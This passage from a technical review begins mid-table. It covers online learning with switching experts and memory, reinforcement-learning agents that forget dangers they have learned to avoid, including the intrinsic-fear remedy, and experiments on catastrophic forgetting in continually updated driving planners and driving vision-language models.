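| Mixing past posteriors, with recent ones weighted more | $m\ln n+k\left[1+\ln(m-1)+2\ln\frac{T-1}{k}+\ln(1+\ln T)\right]$ | 524 |
| Robinson and Herbster | $m\ln n+k\ln\frac{T-1}{k}+(k-m+1)\left[\ln\frac{T-2}{k-m+1}+\ln(m-1)\right]+2k-m+1$ | 470 |
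| Freund's ideal | $\ln\left[\binom{n}{m}\binom{T-1}{k}\,m\,(m-1)^k\right]$ | 247 |

Freund's ideal is the logarithm of the number of possible comparators, counting every way to choose the pool, place the switches and assign an expert to each stretch. The other bounds have similar parts. Finding one expert among $n$ adds $\ln n$ to a bound. The bound for Fixed Share includes this term at the start and again at every switch, 41 times in the example, whereas the bound for a learner with memory includes it only twice, once for each expert in the pool.

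Returning to an old expert isn't free, though. Subtracting Robinson and Herbster's bound from the one for Fixed Share shows that memory lowers the bound only if

$$n>e\,(m-1)\,\frac{T-2}{k-m+1}.$$

If 5,000 trading days run calm, crisis, calm, crisis, then $m=2$ and $k=3$, and memory lowers the bound only if the firm has more than about 6,800 experts. By this measure, a firm with a dozen models gains nothing from memory and would do as well by giving every model a small minimum weight. Memory lowers the bound most when experts recur often, but experts suited to tail events recur rarely.

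Robinson and Herbster get their lower bound by giving each expert a minimum weight that depends on its record. After each round, the learner raises any weight below its minimum and scales down the rest. While an expert does badly, its minimum is multiplied by $1-\theta$ each round, so the learner still forgets exponentially, but much more slowly. With the best choice of $\theta$, the memory lasts about as long as the average gap between returns. Bringing back an expert after ten times that long adds roughly nine more units of loss than bringing one back after an average gap.

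The paper uses portfolios as motivation but contains no financial experiment. It proves that raising weights to a minimum takes strictly less trading than sharing weight among all experts, if both methods start from the same portfolio and use matching minimums and shares. This matters to investors who pay for every trade, but it doesn't show that the method makes money.

All these bounds also assume the best settings for $\alpha$ and, where it applies, $\theta$, which depend on how many switches will occur. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, gives a way to tune $\alpha$ automatically for Fixed Share, at some extra loss. With two crises on record, any estimate of how often to expect a switch will be poor.

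### From a list of experts to a model's parameters

The weights of a continually updated model can take any value, rather than being chosen from a list. This raises the question of whether a learner can benefit when the best parameters keep returning to a few earlier settings. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, preprint, October 2026) addresses this question for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum.

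Whether memory helps depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss curves strongly in every direction, relearning after a switch adds so little regret that the total grows roughly with $k$, and memory isn't needed. For convex losses in general, the best possible regret grows with $\sqrt{kT}$ whether or not the old settings return. Recurrence matters for an intermediate class, the exp-concave losses, which includes squared error in linear regression with bounded data. With $d$ parameters and a small fixed pool of settings, a learner could in principle reach a regret of about $d+k$ by covering the parameter space with a fine grid and treating each grid point as an expert. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$. The known fast methods relearn after each switch, with a regret of about $dk$.

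Assos and colleagues give evidence that this gap is largely unavoidable. If a standard conjecture about finding hidden patterns in random hypergraphs is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee regret much below $k\sqrt d$, even if the comparator alternates between only two settings. Whether a fast method can reduce regret from $dk$ to $k\sqrt d$ is still open. The result doesn't apply directly to deep networks, because their losses are non-convex, but it suggests a practical advantage in saving old checkpoints, since choosing among saved models is the easier, finite-list problem.

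### A ruinous error can fit within the bound

Regret is summed over all days, so a bound on the total only loosely limits the loss on any single day. Suppose that, in the earlier example with three experts, the calm expert loses everything on the first day of the second crisis. An investor who follows the learner that mixes in past posteriors has 99.9% of the money with that expert and keeps 0.08%. The regret for the day is $\ln(1/0.0008)$, or about 7. Bousquet and Warmuth's bound for this update allows a regret of 29 over the 520 days, about four times the regret from this near-total loss. A regret of 29 would leave the investor with less than a trillionth of the comparator's wealth.

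Limiting the loss per round doesn't solve the problem. Herbster and Warmuth have a version of their bound that doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, but it requires the loss in each round to be at most 1. If a developer scores a collision as 1, a harsh stop has to count as a tiny fraction of that. With squared error, the allowance falls from 29 to 14.5, which still leaves room for fourteen more collisions than the comparator has. The bounds also depend on the learner being able to blend predictions without harm. Blending works for money, but if one driving model passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, the average of their paths may run straight into it.

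The learner also incurs losses while it switches experts. In the example, the crisis expert takes seven days to gain most of the weight, and until then most of the money follows experts unsuited to the crisis. If the damage happens in the first hour, or in the two seconds before a collision, remembering the right expert doesn't help unless something other than accumulated losses triggers the switch.

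The theory protects the crisis expert's weight in the combination, but the firm must also have such an expert, and one that it keeps retraining on calm data may forget the crisis. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Freezing and Sleeping*, consider experts that learn either from all the data or only from the stretches in which the comparator uses them. Bousquet and Warmuth's method covers the first case, and Koolen and van Erven provide methods with loss bounds for the second. The second seems clearly safer for a crisis model, although the learner has to identify those stretches itself.

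A firm could get more examples of crises by pooling data from several markets. *Online Multitask Learning with Long-Term Memory* (Herbster, Pasteris and Tse, 2020) extends the theory to several tasks that share a few underlying hypotheses. Pooling would help only if the same expert is right in each market's crisis.

The basic setting also requires the learner to observe every expert's loss in every round, including experts it ignored. A trading firm can approximate this by scoring all its models against recorded prices, as long as its own orders are too small to move the prices. But when a car slows down for a person on the hard shoulder, the learner can't observe the loss of a model that would have continued at full speed.

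## Agents that forget a danger because they avoid it

A model that learns only from the results of its own actions stops getting evidence about a danger once it learns to avoid it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues first reported in 2016 that such a model can then forget the danger and return to it, and they describe the problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018).

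A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Its Q-value for an action in a given state is its estimate of the total reward it will receive if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible.

The agents in the study were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which compute all their Q-values from one shared set of weights. A DQN trains on samples from a replay buffer, a store of past examples. When the buffer is full, new examples replace the oldest ones. Early on, the agent often runs into the catastrophe, so the buffer fills with examples of it and the Q-values of the actions that lead there fall. The agent then avoids those actions, and uneventful examples gradually replace the bad ones. Once the bad examples are gone, training on other states can raise those Q-values through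 the shared weights until the agent tries the dangerous action again. That puts new bad examples into the buffer and restarts the cycle. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians now and then to remember that it shouldn't.

Here the rare case is missing from the training data because the agent has become good at avoiding it, whereas in the earlier hard-shoulder example the developer's choice of logs left it out. An agent that kept a separate table entry for every state wouldn't forget the danger, because learning about one state wouldn't change the entries for the others.

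### Two small games

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to produce the failure. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn she moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to her position. If she goes past either end, she falls and the episode ends. A player who hovers around 0.9 earns about 0.9 a turn indefinitely, while one who always moves right from the middle falls after about fifty turns, having earned less than 40 in total.

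The solution is for the agent to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. A DQN with 128 hidden units quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it came to move right everywhere. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward, which rises all the way to the edge. Presumably a network trained only on safe heights extrapolates the rise to heights beyond its data.

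In Cart-Pole, a standard test, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step. It fails if the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) also reports that ordinary agents that stored too few examples never reached stable performance. Forcing agents to keep taking some random actions, which ought to supply fresh failures, didn't make them stable either. Saunders and colleagues found in *Trial without Error* (2017) that game-playing agents attempted fewer catastrophic actions only when learning was switched off.

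### Why a larger penalty does not solve it

A developer might try to prevent the return by making the catastrophe cost more. In Q-learning, each training step moves the Q-value of the action taken towards a target,

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $a'$ any action available there, and $\gamma$ a factor of at most 1 that discounts later rewards. The penalty is part of $r$, and only in the stored step where the catastrophe happened. Once a buffer of a million steps holds only safe ones, no target contains the penalty, whether it was ten points or ten million.

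A larger penalty can still delay the agent's return to the danger, because the Q-value has further to rise. If the learned aversion fades by a constant proportion at each step, with the same half-life of 69,000 steps as in the weight decay example, a penalty ten times as large adds only about 230,000 steps to the delay.

Keeping all past experience and sampling it evenly does not help enough either. A hundred falls make up 1% of the first 10,000 steps but only 0.001% after ten million. As in the two-input example, the network corrects its errors very slowly when the relevant examples are that rare. Meanwhile, because the formula takes the maximum, it tends to select actions whose value the network overestimates, and the error spreads back to the states that lead there.

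Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often than others, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent needs a notion of the danger zone around a catastrophe. They mention this test only briefly, so it is weak evidence against replay in general.

### Intrinsic fear

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that learns to recognise danger. When a catastrophe happens, the agent puts the states from the last few steps before it into a danger buffer. The number of steps is the fear radius. Earlier states from the same episode go into a safe buffer. The second network trains on batches drawn half from each buffer, and its output $F$ runs from 0 for safe to 1 for dangerous. The agent then subtracts this output, multiplied by a fear factor $\lambda$, from the learning target:

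$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s').$$

The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. Equal sampling gives danger states half the weight in the classifier's training, however long ago the last catastrophe happened. The Q-values still drift in places the agent never visits, but when this drift brings the agent close to the edge, the penalty applies before it falls.

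The penalty therefore has to start early enough for the agent to turn back. With a short radius on Cart-Pole, some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed often. In the bad runs, the classifier flagged only the last five moves, when the pole could no longer be saved. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20. Looking too far ahead can also hurt performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) found that a simulated four-legged robot did best when its safety predictor looked half a second ahead. It tended to do worse with a full second, partly because it became too cautious.

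In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs of the game. On Cart-Pole, these agents did far better than ordinary DQNs. Lipton and colleagues also tested the method on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe and using a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, the method raised the score and the agent lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, the score rose but the agent lost lives about as often as before.

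The largest improvement came in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. The ordinary DQN never scored in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. But the DQN had nothing to forget, because it had never learned to cross. Intrinsic fear must have helped in another way, probably by giving feedback long before the first point. The clearest evidence of forgetting comes from the two small games, one of which Lipton and colleagues built to show it.

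Equal sampling also makes the classifier overestimate danger. If one state in 1,000 is dangerous, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real chance of about 0.1%. With a fear factor of 40, the agent would still subtract 20 points, in a game where the reward is at most 1 point per turn. A car trained this way might brake for almost anything that resembled a past accident.

### How much reward the caution can cost

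Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the reward lost to this caution. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the original rewards, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share of time it spends in danger states. Let $\pi_F$ be the best policy once the agent subtracts the fear penalty. If $\eta$ is average reward per step, then

$$\eta(\pi_F)\ \ge\ \eta(\pi^*)-\lambda\varepsilon.$$

The penalty lowers the score of $\pi^*$ by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, and $\pi_F$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ when both are penalized. Removing the penalty cannot lower the score of $\pi_F$. The same comparison implies that $\pi_F$ spends no more time in danger states than $\pi^*$ does.

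Suppose the best policy earns a reward of 0.90 per step and spends 0.1% of its time in danger states. With a fear factor of 40, the cautious policy loses at most 0.04 per step, so it earns at least 0.86. If the best policy instead spends 2.5% of its time in danger states, the loss could be as large as 1, the entire range of possible rewards, so any policy would satisfy the guarantee.

The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, an accurate classifier, and training that finds the best policy for the altered target. A second theorem allows for classifier errors, whose effect shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows. But those examples have to represent the states that the final policy visits, and an appendix adds another term because the policy changes while the classifier is learning. Neither theorem shows that a network still in training won't forget the danger.

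The assumption that the best policy rarely enters danger states may also fail for driving. In dense traffic, even an excellent driver is often a second or two from a possible collision. A firm that earns its income by holding risky bonds is also often near danger. In both cases, a wide fear radius would make $\varepsilon$ large, and a narrow one might give the warning too late.

### Evidence from newer agents

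No one seems to have repeated these experiments directly with a modern agent, but several recent studies test parts of the loop. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) found that a simulated parking agent with a million-step buffer kept its first skill until newer data had replaced much of the old. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that forgetting was high and unstable in Q-learning with small buffers.

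*Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar cycle. The researchers trained an agent on a maze until it succeeded 80% of the time, then moved it to an empty grid until its success in the maze fell to 10% or less. The agent forgot and relearned the maze every time. In some runs, each round of forgetting took longer than the last, and in others the cycle stayed regular. In both this study and the parking one, the researchers changed the task, whereas in the avoidance loop the agent's own behaviour changes the data.

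In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained an agent to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then retrained it on a lake with different holes. Its share of safe crossings on the old lake fell from 100% to 10%, even though it still chose a safe move in 88% of the dangerous positions. In a second game, the retrained agent would have chosen an unsafe move in about 7% of dangerous positions, yet every episode remained safe, presumably because its route missed those positions. An agent that avoids a danger could similarly forget how to handle it without failing until something forces it off its usual route.

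Keeping the right data may not be enough if the part of the agent that chooses actions doesn't train on them. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) studied agents with a separate network that predicts what will happen next. With replay, that network kept the information needed for the old tasks, but the part that chooses actions still lost the behaviour. Continual practice on predicted episodes restored it, though only in simple grid worlds.

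Some newer designs resemble intrinsic fear. Ju and colleagues keep separate safe and unsafe buffers and sample them at a fixed ratio, explicitly because failures become rare as the robot improves. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a predicted danger signal from a driving agent's learning target. By contrast, *Self-ReSET* (2026), a method for training language models to recover from unsafe reasoning, stores the beginnings of unsafe attempts. When the store is full, it discards the oldest to keep the examples close to the current model's behaviour. Only new errors replace old ones, so a model that stopped making errors would keep all its stored examples. But if it began making a new kind of error, those examples could replace the old kind.

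Further training doesn't always remove safe behaviour. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four language models to use tools safely and then to be more helpful, and the models kept 84% of the safety gains. However, the second stage used a fixed dataset, so the experiment didn't test the avoidance loop, in which a model's caution removes dangerous situations from its later training data.

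### Fleets and trading desks

The loop can affect a fleet if fixing a failure also removes that kind of scene from the training data. A car that has learned to slow for breakdowns still passes them, so its logs still contain the scene and the right response, and training on those logs would reinforce that response. But according to Hu and colleagues, most learning-based driving pipelines identify failures after the fact and retrain periodically. If a developer selects training scenes mainly because the model failed in them, a successful fix removes the scene from the training set even though it remains common on the road.

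Suppose a fleet mishandles 1,000 cut-ins a month, and its developer trains on the failures of the latest three months. Three months after a fix that prevents 95% of these failures, the training set contains 150 cut-ins instead of 3,000. If the next model handles cut-ins worse, failures rise and the set fills with them again, much as the replay buffer does in Adventure Seeker. The developer can break this cycle by keeping the old cases, which a DQN with a fixed-size buffer discards.

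A fix can also keep the car out of a situation. A car that learns to leave long gaps seldom has to brake hard close behind another car, so its logs soon contain few examples of such braking. But it still needs the skill when another driver cuts in.

Fleets can also log human drivers, who follow too closely and have near misses regardless of what the model has learned. If the developer selects these recordings for training, they could supply the situations that the model avoids. They are a weaker safeguard for a driverless fleet, whose sensors mostly record human driving from outside the car. Recordings of safe driving also don't show what a worse action would have caused, a gap that *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) also describes in a robot's safety training. A model that estimates the consequences of its actions needs that information, though an imitation model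 can work without it.

Among trading models, the loop is most plausible in those that learn from their own profits and losses. Suppose a model buys bonds when the gap between buying and selling prices is wide, loses heavily in a funding squeeze, and stops buying them. If it trains on its last 250 days of trades, those losses drop out of the training data a year later, and it may start buying again. As in Adventure Seeker, the reward can rise right up to the point of danger, because the widest gaps often offer the largest profit just before a squeeze.

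Market prices are available whether or not the model trades, so a firm whose orders are too small to move them can calculate what its abandoned positions would have gained or lost, just as it can score experts it ignored. The model can therefore keep learning about a danger while avoiding it. Ordinary recency weighting can still make it forget a crisis, because the crisis prices drop out of a short training window.

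Prices are less informative when the trader is large or the bond is illiquid. They don't show whether anyone would have accepted the model's order or how far it would have moved the price, and both matter most in a squeeze. The firm could keep collecting this evidence by taking very small positions of the kind that lost money, although small orders reveal little about the effect of large ones.

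## Experiments on driving models updated with new data

Most learned driving models imitate recordings of human drivers, so what they forget depends on which recordings developers train them on and in what order. Li and colleagues varied both in unusual detail for their benchmark, ContinualDrive. They updated two planners seven times each and compared the results with the deployed checkpoint.

A planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. It receives the positions of nearby road users, a map and a route, so these experiments don't test whether the system can recognise objects in camera images. Li and colleagues used two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. They trained the deployed checkpoint of PlanTF themselves on 300,000 samples from three kinds of scene. For Diffusion Planner they used the official release, which drives much better.

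The new data came from nuPlan, a public collection of real driving logs. Li and colleagues sorted 413,939 samples into seven groups named after driving situations: crossing junctions with traffic lights, following another car, cornering hard, driving near several vehicles, waiting for pedestrians, passing pickup and drop-off areas, and standing in traffic. The names describe the groups poorly. In the group for following another car, 93% of the training samples have no car ahead, and the training samples in the pickup and drop-off group all come from car parks.

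Each update made 20 passes over one group, using one of four methods:

- Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the network.
- Adapter training freezes the original network and trains small added layers, which amount to 1.6% of PlanTF's parameters and 0.6% of Diffusion Planner's.
- Replay is adapter training that also mixes in 512 stored samples from each group already completed.
- Gradient projection is adapter training that removes from each gradient the directions that mattered for earlier groups.

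In one run that Li and colleagues traced, about 10% of the change to part of the adapter was still in the protected directions, because the optimiser rescales the gradients after the projection.

Li and colleagues ran every combination of planner and method three times, twice in one order with different random seeds and once in reverse order, for a total of 24 runs. They then tested each planner in 56 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds, eight for each group. nuPlan's closed-loop score rates the driving from 0 to 1. A planner passes a scenario if it causes no collision, keeps to the drivable area and the right direction, and makes a minimum amount of progress.

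| Score after the last update | PlanTF, "stationary" group last | PlanTF, reverse order | Diffusion Planner, "stationary" group last | Diffusion Planner, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed checkpoint | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.364 | 0.538 | 0.679 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 0.454 | 0.318 | 0.776 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.828 | 0.786 |
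| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.406 | 0.510 | 0.832 | 0.821 |

### No measurable improvement

None of the 24 runs produced a final version that measurably improved on the deployed checkpoint. Li and colleagues compared the two on score and pass rate, first with other vehicles repeating their recorded movements and then with vehicles that react. None of the 96 confidence intervals for the differences lay entirely above zero.

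Diffusion Planner had little room to improve, because its deployed checkpoint already passed 48 of the 56 scenarios. PlanTF had more room, since its deployed checkpoint passed only 32, but it also got worse. Over PlanTF's 12 runs, the final versions failed 146 of the 384 cases that the deployed checkpoint had passed, and passed only 56 of the 288 that it had failed.

A modest gain could go unnoticed with 56 scenarios, so Li and colleagues tested the final versions from one order and seed on a panel of 630. All eight scored below the deployed checkpoint. Diffusion Planner with replay had seemed to gain 0.005 on the small panel. On the larger one, it scored 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with gradient projection, against 0.851 for the deployed checkpoint. These scores have no confidence intervals, but they make it unlikely that either method produced a worthwhile gain.

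Forgetting explains only part of this result. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained each planner on all seven groups at once, in random order. Under full fine-tuning, PlanTF then scored 0.480 instead of 0.258, and Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822 instead of 0.318. So most of the loss in these two cases came from learning the groups one after another. But no jointly trained version beat its deployed checkpoint on the closed-loop score either. The new data or the training recipe apparently offered little to gain. A developer whose updated model drives worse than the old one therefore can't assume that the order of training caused the decline. Like the updates, the joint runs left out the data from before deployment, so they don't show what retraining on all the data would achieve.

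### One update caused most of Diffusion Planner's losses

With adapters alone, Diffusion Planner still scored 0.786 after six updates, but its score fell to 0.318 when it then trained on the "stationary" group. The final version failed 28 of the 48 scenarios that the deployed checkpoint had passed.

Only 4% of the group's training samples are labeled "stationary in traffic", so the name alone doesn't support the conclusion that the planner had learned to stand still.

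Training on the "stationary" group made the model worse on the other six groups wherever it came in the sequence. Li and colleagues measured error as the average distance between the planned and the recorded path on those six groups. It rose by about 8 metres when the "stationary" group came last, 9.3 metres when it came first, and 9.9 metres when it came fourth, in a third ordering. The amount of data wasn't the whole cause, because the error still rose by 3.9 metres when every group had only 10,000 samples, far more than after any other update.

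The position of the "stationary" group determined whether the damage remained at the end. In the reverse order, six more updates followed and the planner recovered to 0.776. In the third order, the very next update undid the damage. Replay's apparent benefit therefore also depended on the group's position. Replay finished 0.510 ahead of plain adapters when the group came last, 0.046 ahead when it came fourth, and 0.011 ahead when it came first.

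In the third order, the worst intermediate version had an average path error of 12.6 metres without replay and 4.1 metres with it. A developer who tested only the final version would miss this and might conclude that replay made little difference. Every intermediate version would have been a candidate for release, and if the worst one had been released, passengers would have ridden in cars using it until the next update.

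Replay couldn't help when the "stationary" group came first. Li and colleagues stored samples only from completed updates, so there was nothing to replay yet, and the planner collapsed just as it did with plain adapters. When the group came last, replay removed nearly 99% of the increase in path error.

Freezing the original network gave no protection by itself. In the three main runs, the "stationary" update did 1.75 to 2 times as much damage to other groups with adapters as with full fine-tuning. LoRA, which trains small corrections to a frozen network's weights, lost less but still ended at 0.527 when the group came last. Adapters and LoRA both left the original weights intact, but the planner's output also depends on the added parts, which had been trained on the latest group.

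The training recipe may have contributed to the collapse. The official Diffusion Planner uses a running average of its weights, while Li and colleagues trained and tested the raw weights. They acknowledge that the failure may be specific to this combination and this group. Other groups trained in the same way caused no collapse, so the recipe can't be the only cause.

The order of the data generally affected how the methods compared much more than the random seed did. Li and colleagues measured agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). For Diffusion Planner, the rankings of the four methods agreed at 0.84 between the two seeds but at −0.03 between the forward and reverse orders. For PlanTF, the values were 0.95 and 0.41. Of 83 findings that one method beat another, only nine held up under both a new seed and the reverse order. Repeating the experiment with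 different seeds, the usual precaution, would have missed nearly all of the effect of order.

### Losses that backward transfer left out

PlanTF's backward transfer was near zero, but most of its loss had happened before the period that measure covers. Li and colleagues traced much of the loss to the first update. In the forward order, that update accounted for 44% to 93% of the loss present when each group had just been learned, depending on the method. PlanTF showed no further detectable loss in the simulations when compared with its version after the first update.

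That first update used the group named after junctions with traffic lights, one of the three kinds of scene on which PlanTF had trained before deployment. So the most harmful step used familiar material, where a developer would have had little reason to expect trouble. (For full fine-tuning, the way the network normalises its inputs during training may have added to the loss.)

The near-zero average also hid the 116 lost and 117 gained passes. On average, a single PlanTF update changed the result in 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it trained on. The deployed checkpoint passed 32 scenarios. With full fine-tuning, the planner failed every one of them at least once during the seven updates, although it passed 13 of them again by the end. With replay, it failed 23 of the 32 at least once. A fleet that received all seven versions would have had a different set of failures after each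 release.

Diffusion Planner lost 32 of its 48 passes at some point with plain adapters. Protection reduced this to eight with replay and four with gradient projection.

Some of these changes are no larger than the variation between seeds. With full fine-tuning, PlanTF's results differed from the deployed checkpoint's in 23 scenarios, while its two seeds differed from each other in only four, so most of the changes were systematic. With gradient projection, PlanTF's results differed from the checkpoint's in 12 scenarios, and the two seeds differed from each other in 13.

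Li and colleagues report the same discrepancy in models that predict the movements of other road users. In *Toward Zero-Forget Continual Learning for Interactive Trajectory Prediction* (2026), they tracked forgetting case by case and found that models forgot some cases while the averages looked stable.

### High-speed driving, which no update included

Li and colleagues tested an eighth group, high-speed driving, but never trained on it during the updates. This part of the experiment comes closest to a tail event, because the planner has to keep a skill that the new data don't cover.

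Replay and gradient projection protected Diffusion Planner well on the seven groups in the stream but less well on high-speed scenes, where the average path error rose from 4.7 metres to 7.9 with replay and 7.2 with projection. More than half of the increase appeared after the first update, when Li and colleagues also switched to the raw weights, so some of the increase may not be due to the new data.

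The simulation results were more reassuring. With replay or projection, the Diffusion Planner still passed all eight scenarios, although all 12 runs scored lower than the deployed checkpoint at high speed. With full fine-tuning or plain adapters in the forward order, the high-speed scores fell to between 0.125 and 0.377.

PlanTF had trained on high-speed scenes before deployment. With replay, its score on them was 0.756 at the end of one forward-order run, slightly above the deployed checkpoint's 0.732. In the reverse order, it ended at 0.233. The difference is large, and it occurred with replay, the method that did best on the groups in the stream, but eight scenarios are too few for a firm conclusion.

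If a developer started filling a replay store only after deployment, the store would contain no recording of a person beside a broken-down car unless the new logs included one. Other stored scenes may still help by limiting how much the shared weights change, which could explain why Diffusion Planner kept passing its high-speed scenarios.

### Fine-tuned models that overlook unusual objects

Some developers build driving systems on vision-language models, which are trained on huge collections of images and text from outside driving. They hope the models' broad knowledge will cover situations missing from driving data. But fine-tuning the models on driving scenes can erase some of that knowledge. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this loss in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, using a benchmark called Fidelity Driving Bench.

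Unlike ContinualDrive, this benchmark consists of rare scenes. Mao and colleagues combined 15 driving datasets and had a language model list the elements in each scene. They then gave every element $e$ a rarity score,

$$r(e)=\log\frac{N+\alpha}{n_e+\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $n_e$ is the number that contain the element, and $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite. To take invented counts, if 50,000 of 200,000 images contain a pedestrian and five contain geese, then with $\alpha=1$ the pedestrian scores 1.4 and the geese 10.4. Adding up the scores, with a correction for images that simply contain many objects, gives the rarity of a whole scene. Mao and colleagues took the rarest 1.25%, about 2,500 images, and reviewed them by hand to arrive at a test set of 1,000.

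In the main test, a model looks at an image and names the objects a driver should notice. A language model compares the answer with a reference list and awards 1 point for an object the answer clearly mentions, 0.5 for a vague mention and 0 for none. The average, as a percentage, is the recall $R$. Retention compares the recall before and after fine-tuning:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{R_{\text{after}}}{R_{\text{before}}}.$$

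The general-purpose model InternVL3-8B had a recall of 55.2. RecogDrive-8B, a driving model built from it, had a recall of 41.3, or 75% of the original. RecogDrive-8B scored higher on questions about traffic, 45.5 compared with 42.4, so a developer who tested only those questions would have seen an improvement.

| Driving model | Recall before | Recall after | Retention, recomputed | Retention, as printed |
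|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecogDrive-8B | 55.2 | 41.3 | 75% | 74% |
| RecogDrive-2B | 50.8 | 36.1 | 71% | 71% |
| ImpromptuVLA-3B | 36.8 | 25.2 | 68% | 68.4% |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 47.7 | 32.2 | 68% | 67.5% |
| Mini-Intern-BDDX | 37.1 | 19.8 | 53% | 53.5% |
| SafeAuto-DriveLM | 19.1 | 8.3 | 43% | 41.8% |
| Mini-Intern-DriveLM | 37.1 | 13.3 | 36% | 35.9% |
| SafeAuto-BDDX | 19.1 | 6.1 | 32% | 31.5% |
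| WiseAD | 19.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 30% |

The printed values for WiseAD and SafeAuto-DriveLM don't follow from the published recalls. With these values corrected, all nine models still lost at least a quarter of their recall. Gains offset losses in the retention ratio, so a model may have stopped mentioning more objects than the ratio suggests.

Mao and colleagues conclude that training on diverse data reduces forgetting, because the models trained on many datasets retained the most. But those models also differ in their starting point and training method. Mini-Intern and SafeAuto each have one version fine-tuned on BDD-X and another fine-tuned on DriveLM. Mini-Intern retained more after BDD-X, while SafeAuto retained more after DriveLM, so neither dataset consistently led to less forgetting.

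In their own, better-controlled experiment, they fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 180,000 driving scenes in several ways. Retention was 64.3% with full fine-tuning, 64.6% with LoRA and 79.0% with their method, the Driving Expert Adapter. The adapter leaves the original model frozen, picks a learned prompt to suit the question, and sends the input through small modules that specialise in different kinds of scene. It also did best on traffic questions, scoring 41.0 against 28.7 for the original model.

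LoRA did poorly on both recall and traffic questions. Its recall differed from that of full fine-tuning by only 0.2 points, although Mao and colleagues describe it as forgetting less. LoRA lowered the score on traffic questions to 22.3, while full fine-tuning raised it to 35.4. In a further test, LoRA lowered the recall of all six base models, with retention between 43% and 71%. The Driving Expert Adapter also lost about a fifth of the original recall, even though it changed none of the original weights.

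This experiment gives mixed support to the claim about diversity. ImpromptuVLA-3B, which starts from the same model and was trained on data from eight sources, retained 68.4%, compared with 64.3% for full fine-tuning on the new 15-source collection. With the Driving Expert Adapter, the larger collection did help, with retention of 79.0% against 76.0%. The training recipes may differ in other ways, but more varied data didn't prevent forgetting by itself.

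The main judge was Qwen3-Max, and a related Qwen model drafted the reference lists before people corrected them. Mao and colleagues repeated the evaluation with judges from Google and OpenAI and got almost the same ranking, so favouritism by one judge is unlikely. However, all these scores could still understate what the driving models recognise, because the judges saw only what the models wrote. A model trained on short, practical answers may recognise the geese but leave them out, and the benchmark would count them as missed.

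The evaluation also scores descriptions of scenes rather than driving. Mao and colleagues show a case in which RecogDrive overlooks curbs and rocks that InternVL3-8B had recognised, and plans an unsafe path. But this is a selected example, and the 1,000 test scenes are still images, so no car could act in them. The comparison also starts from a general-purpose model not yet adapted to driving, so it measures forgetting caused by the first adaptation. A later update to a deployed driving model might cause more or less forgetting.

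### Predicting where other vehicles will go

A driving system usually also predicts the movements of the vehicles around it. *H2C* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a prediction network on recordings from up to eight locations, one after another. The locations include intersections, roundabouts and motorway merges in the United States, China and Germany. The network was trained on each sample only once. It predicted six possible positions for a vehicle three seconds ahead, and the error was the distance from the closest of these to the vehicle's true position.

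Without protection, the network forgot quickly. After training at the first intersection, 21.6% of its predictions there fell outside a tolerance of one to two metres. This share rose to 28.5% after it trained on a roundabout and to 50.4% after it trained on a second. After training on all eight locations in turn, its average error was 2.35 metres, compared with 0.84 metres for a network trained on all eight at once.

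H2C is a form of replay with two stores. One holds a random selection of past samples, and the other favours samples that would push the weights in different directions. The network is trained on both, and also to reproduce the predictions it made when it first received each sample. Its average error over eight locations was 0.91 metres.

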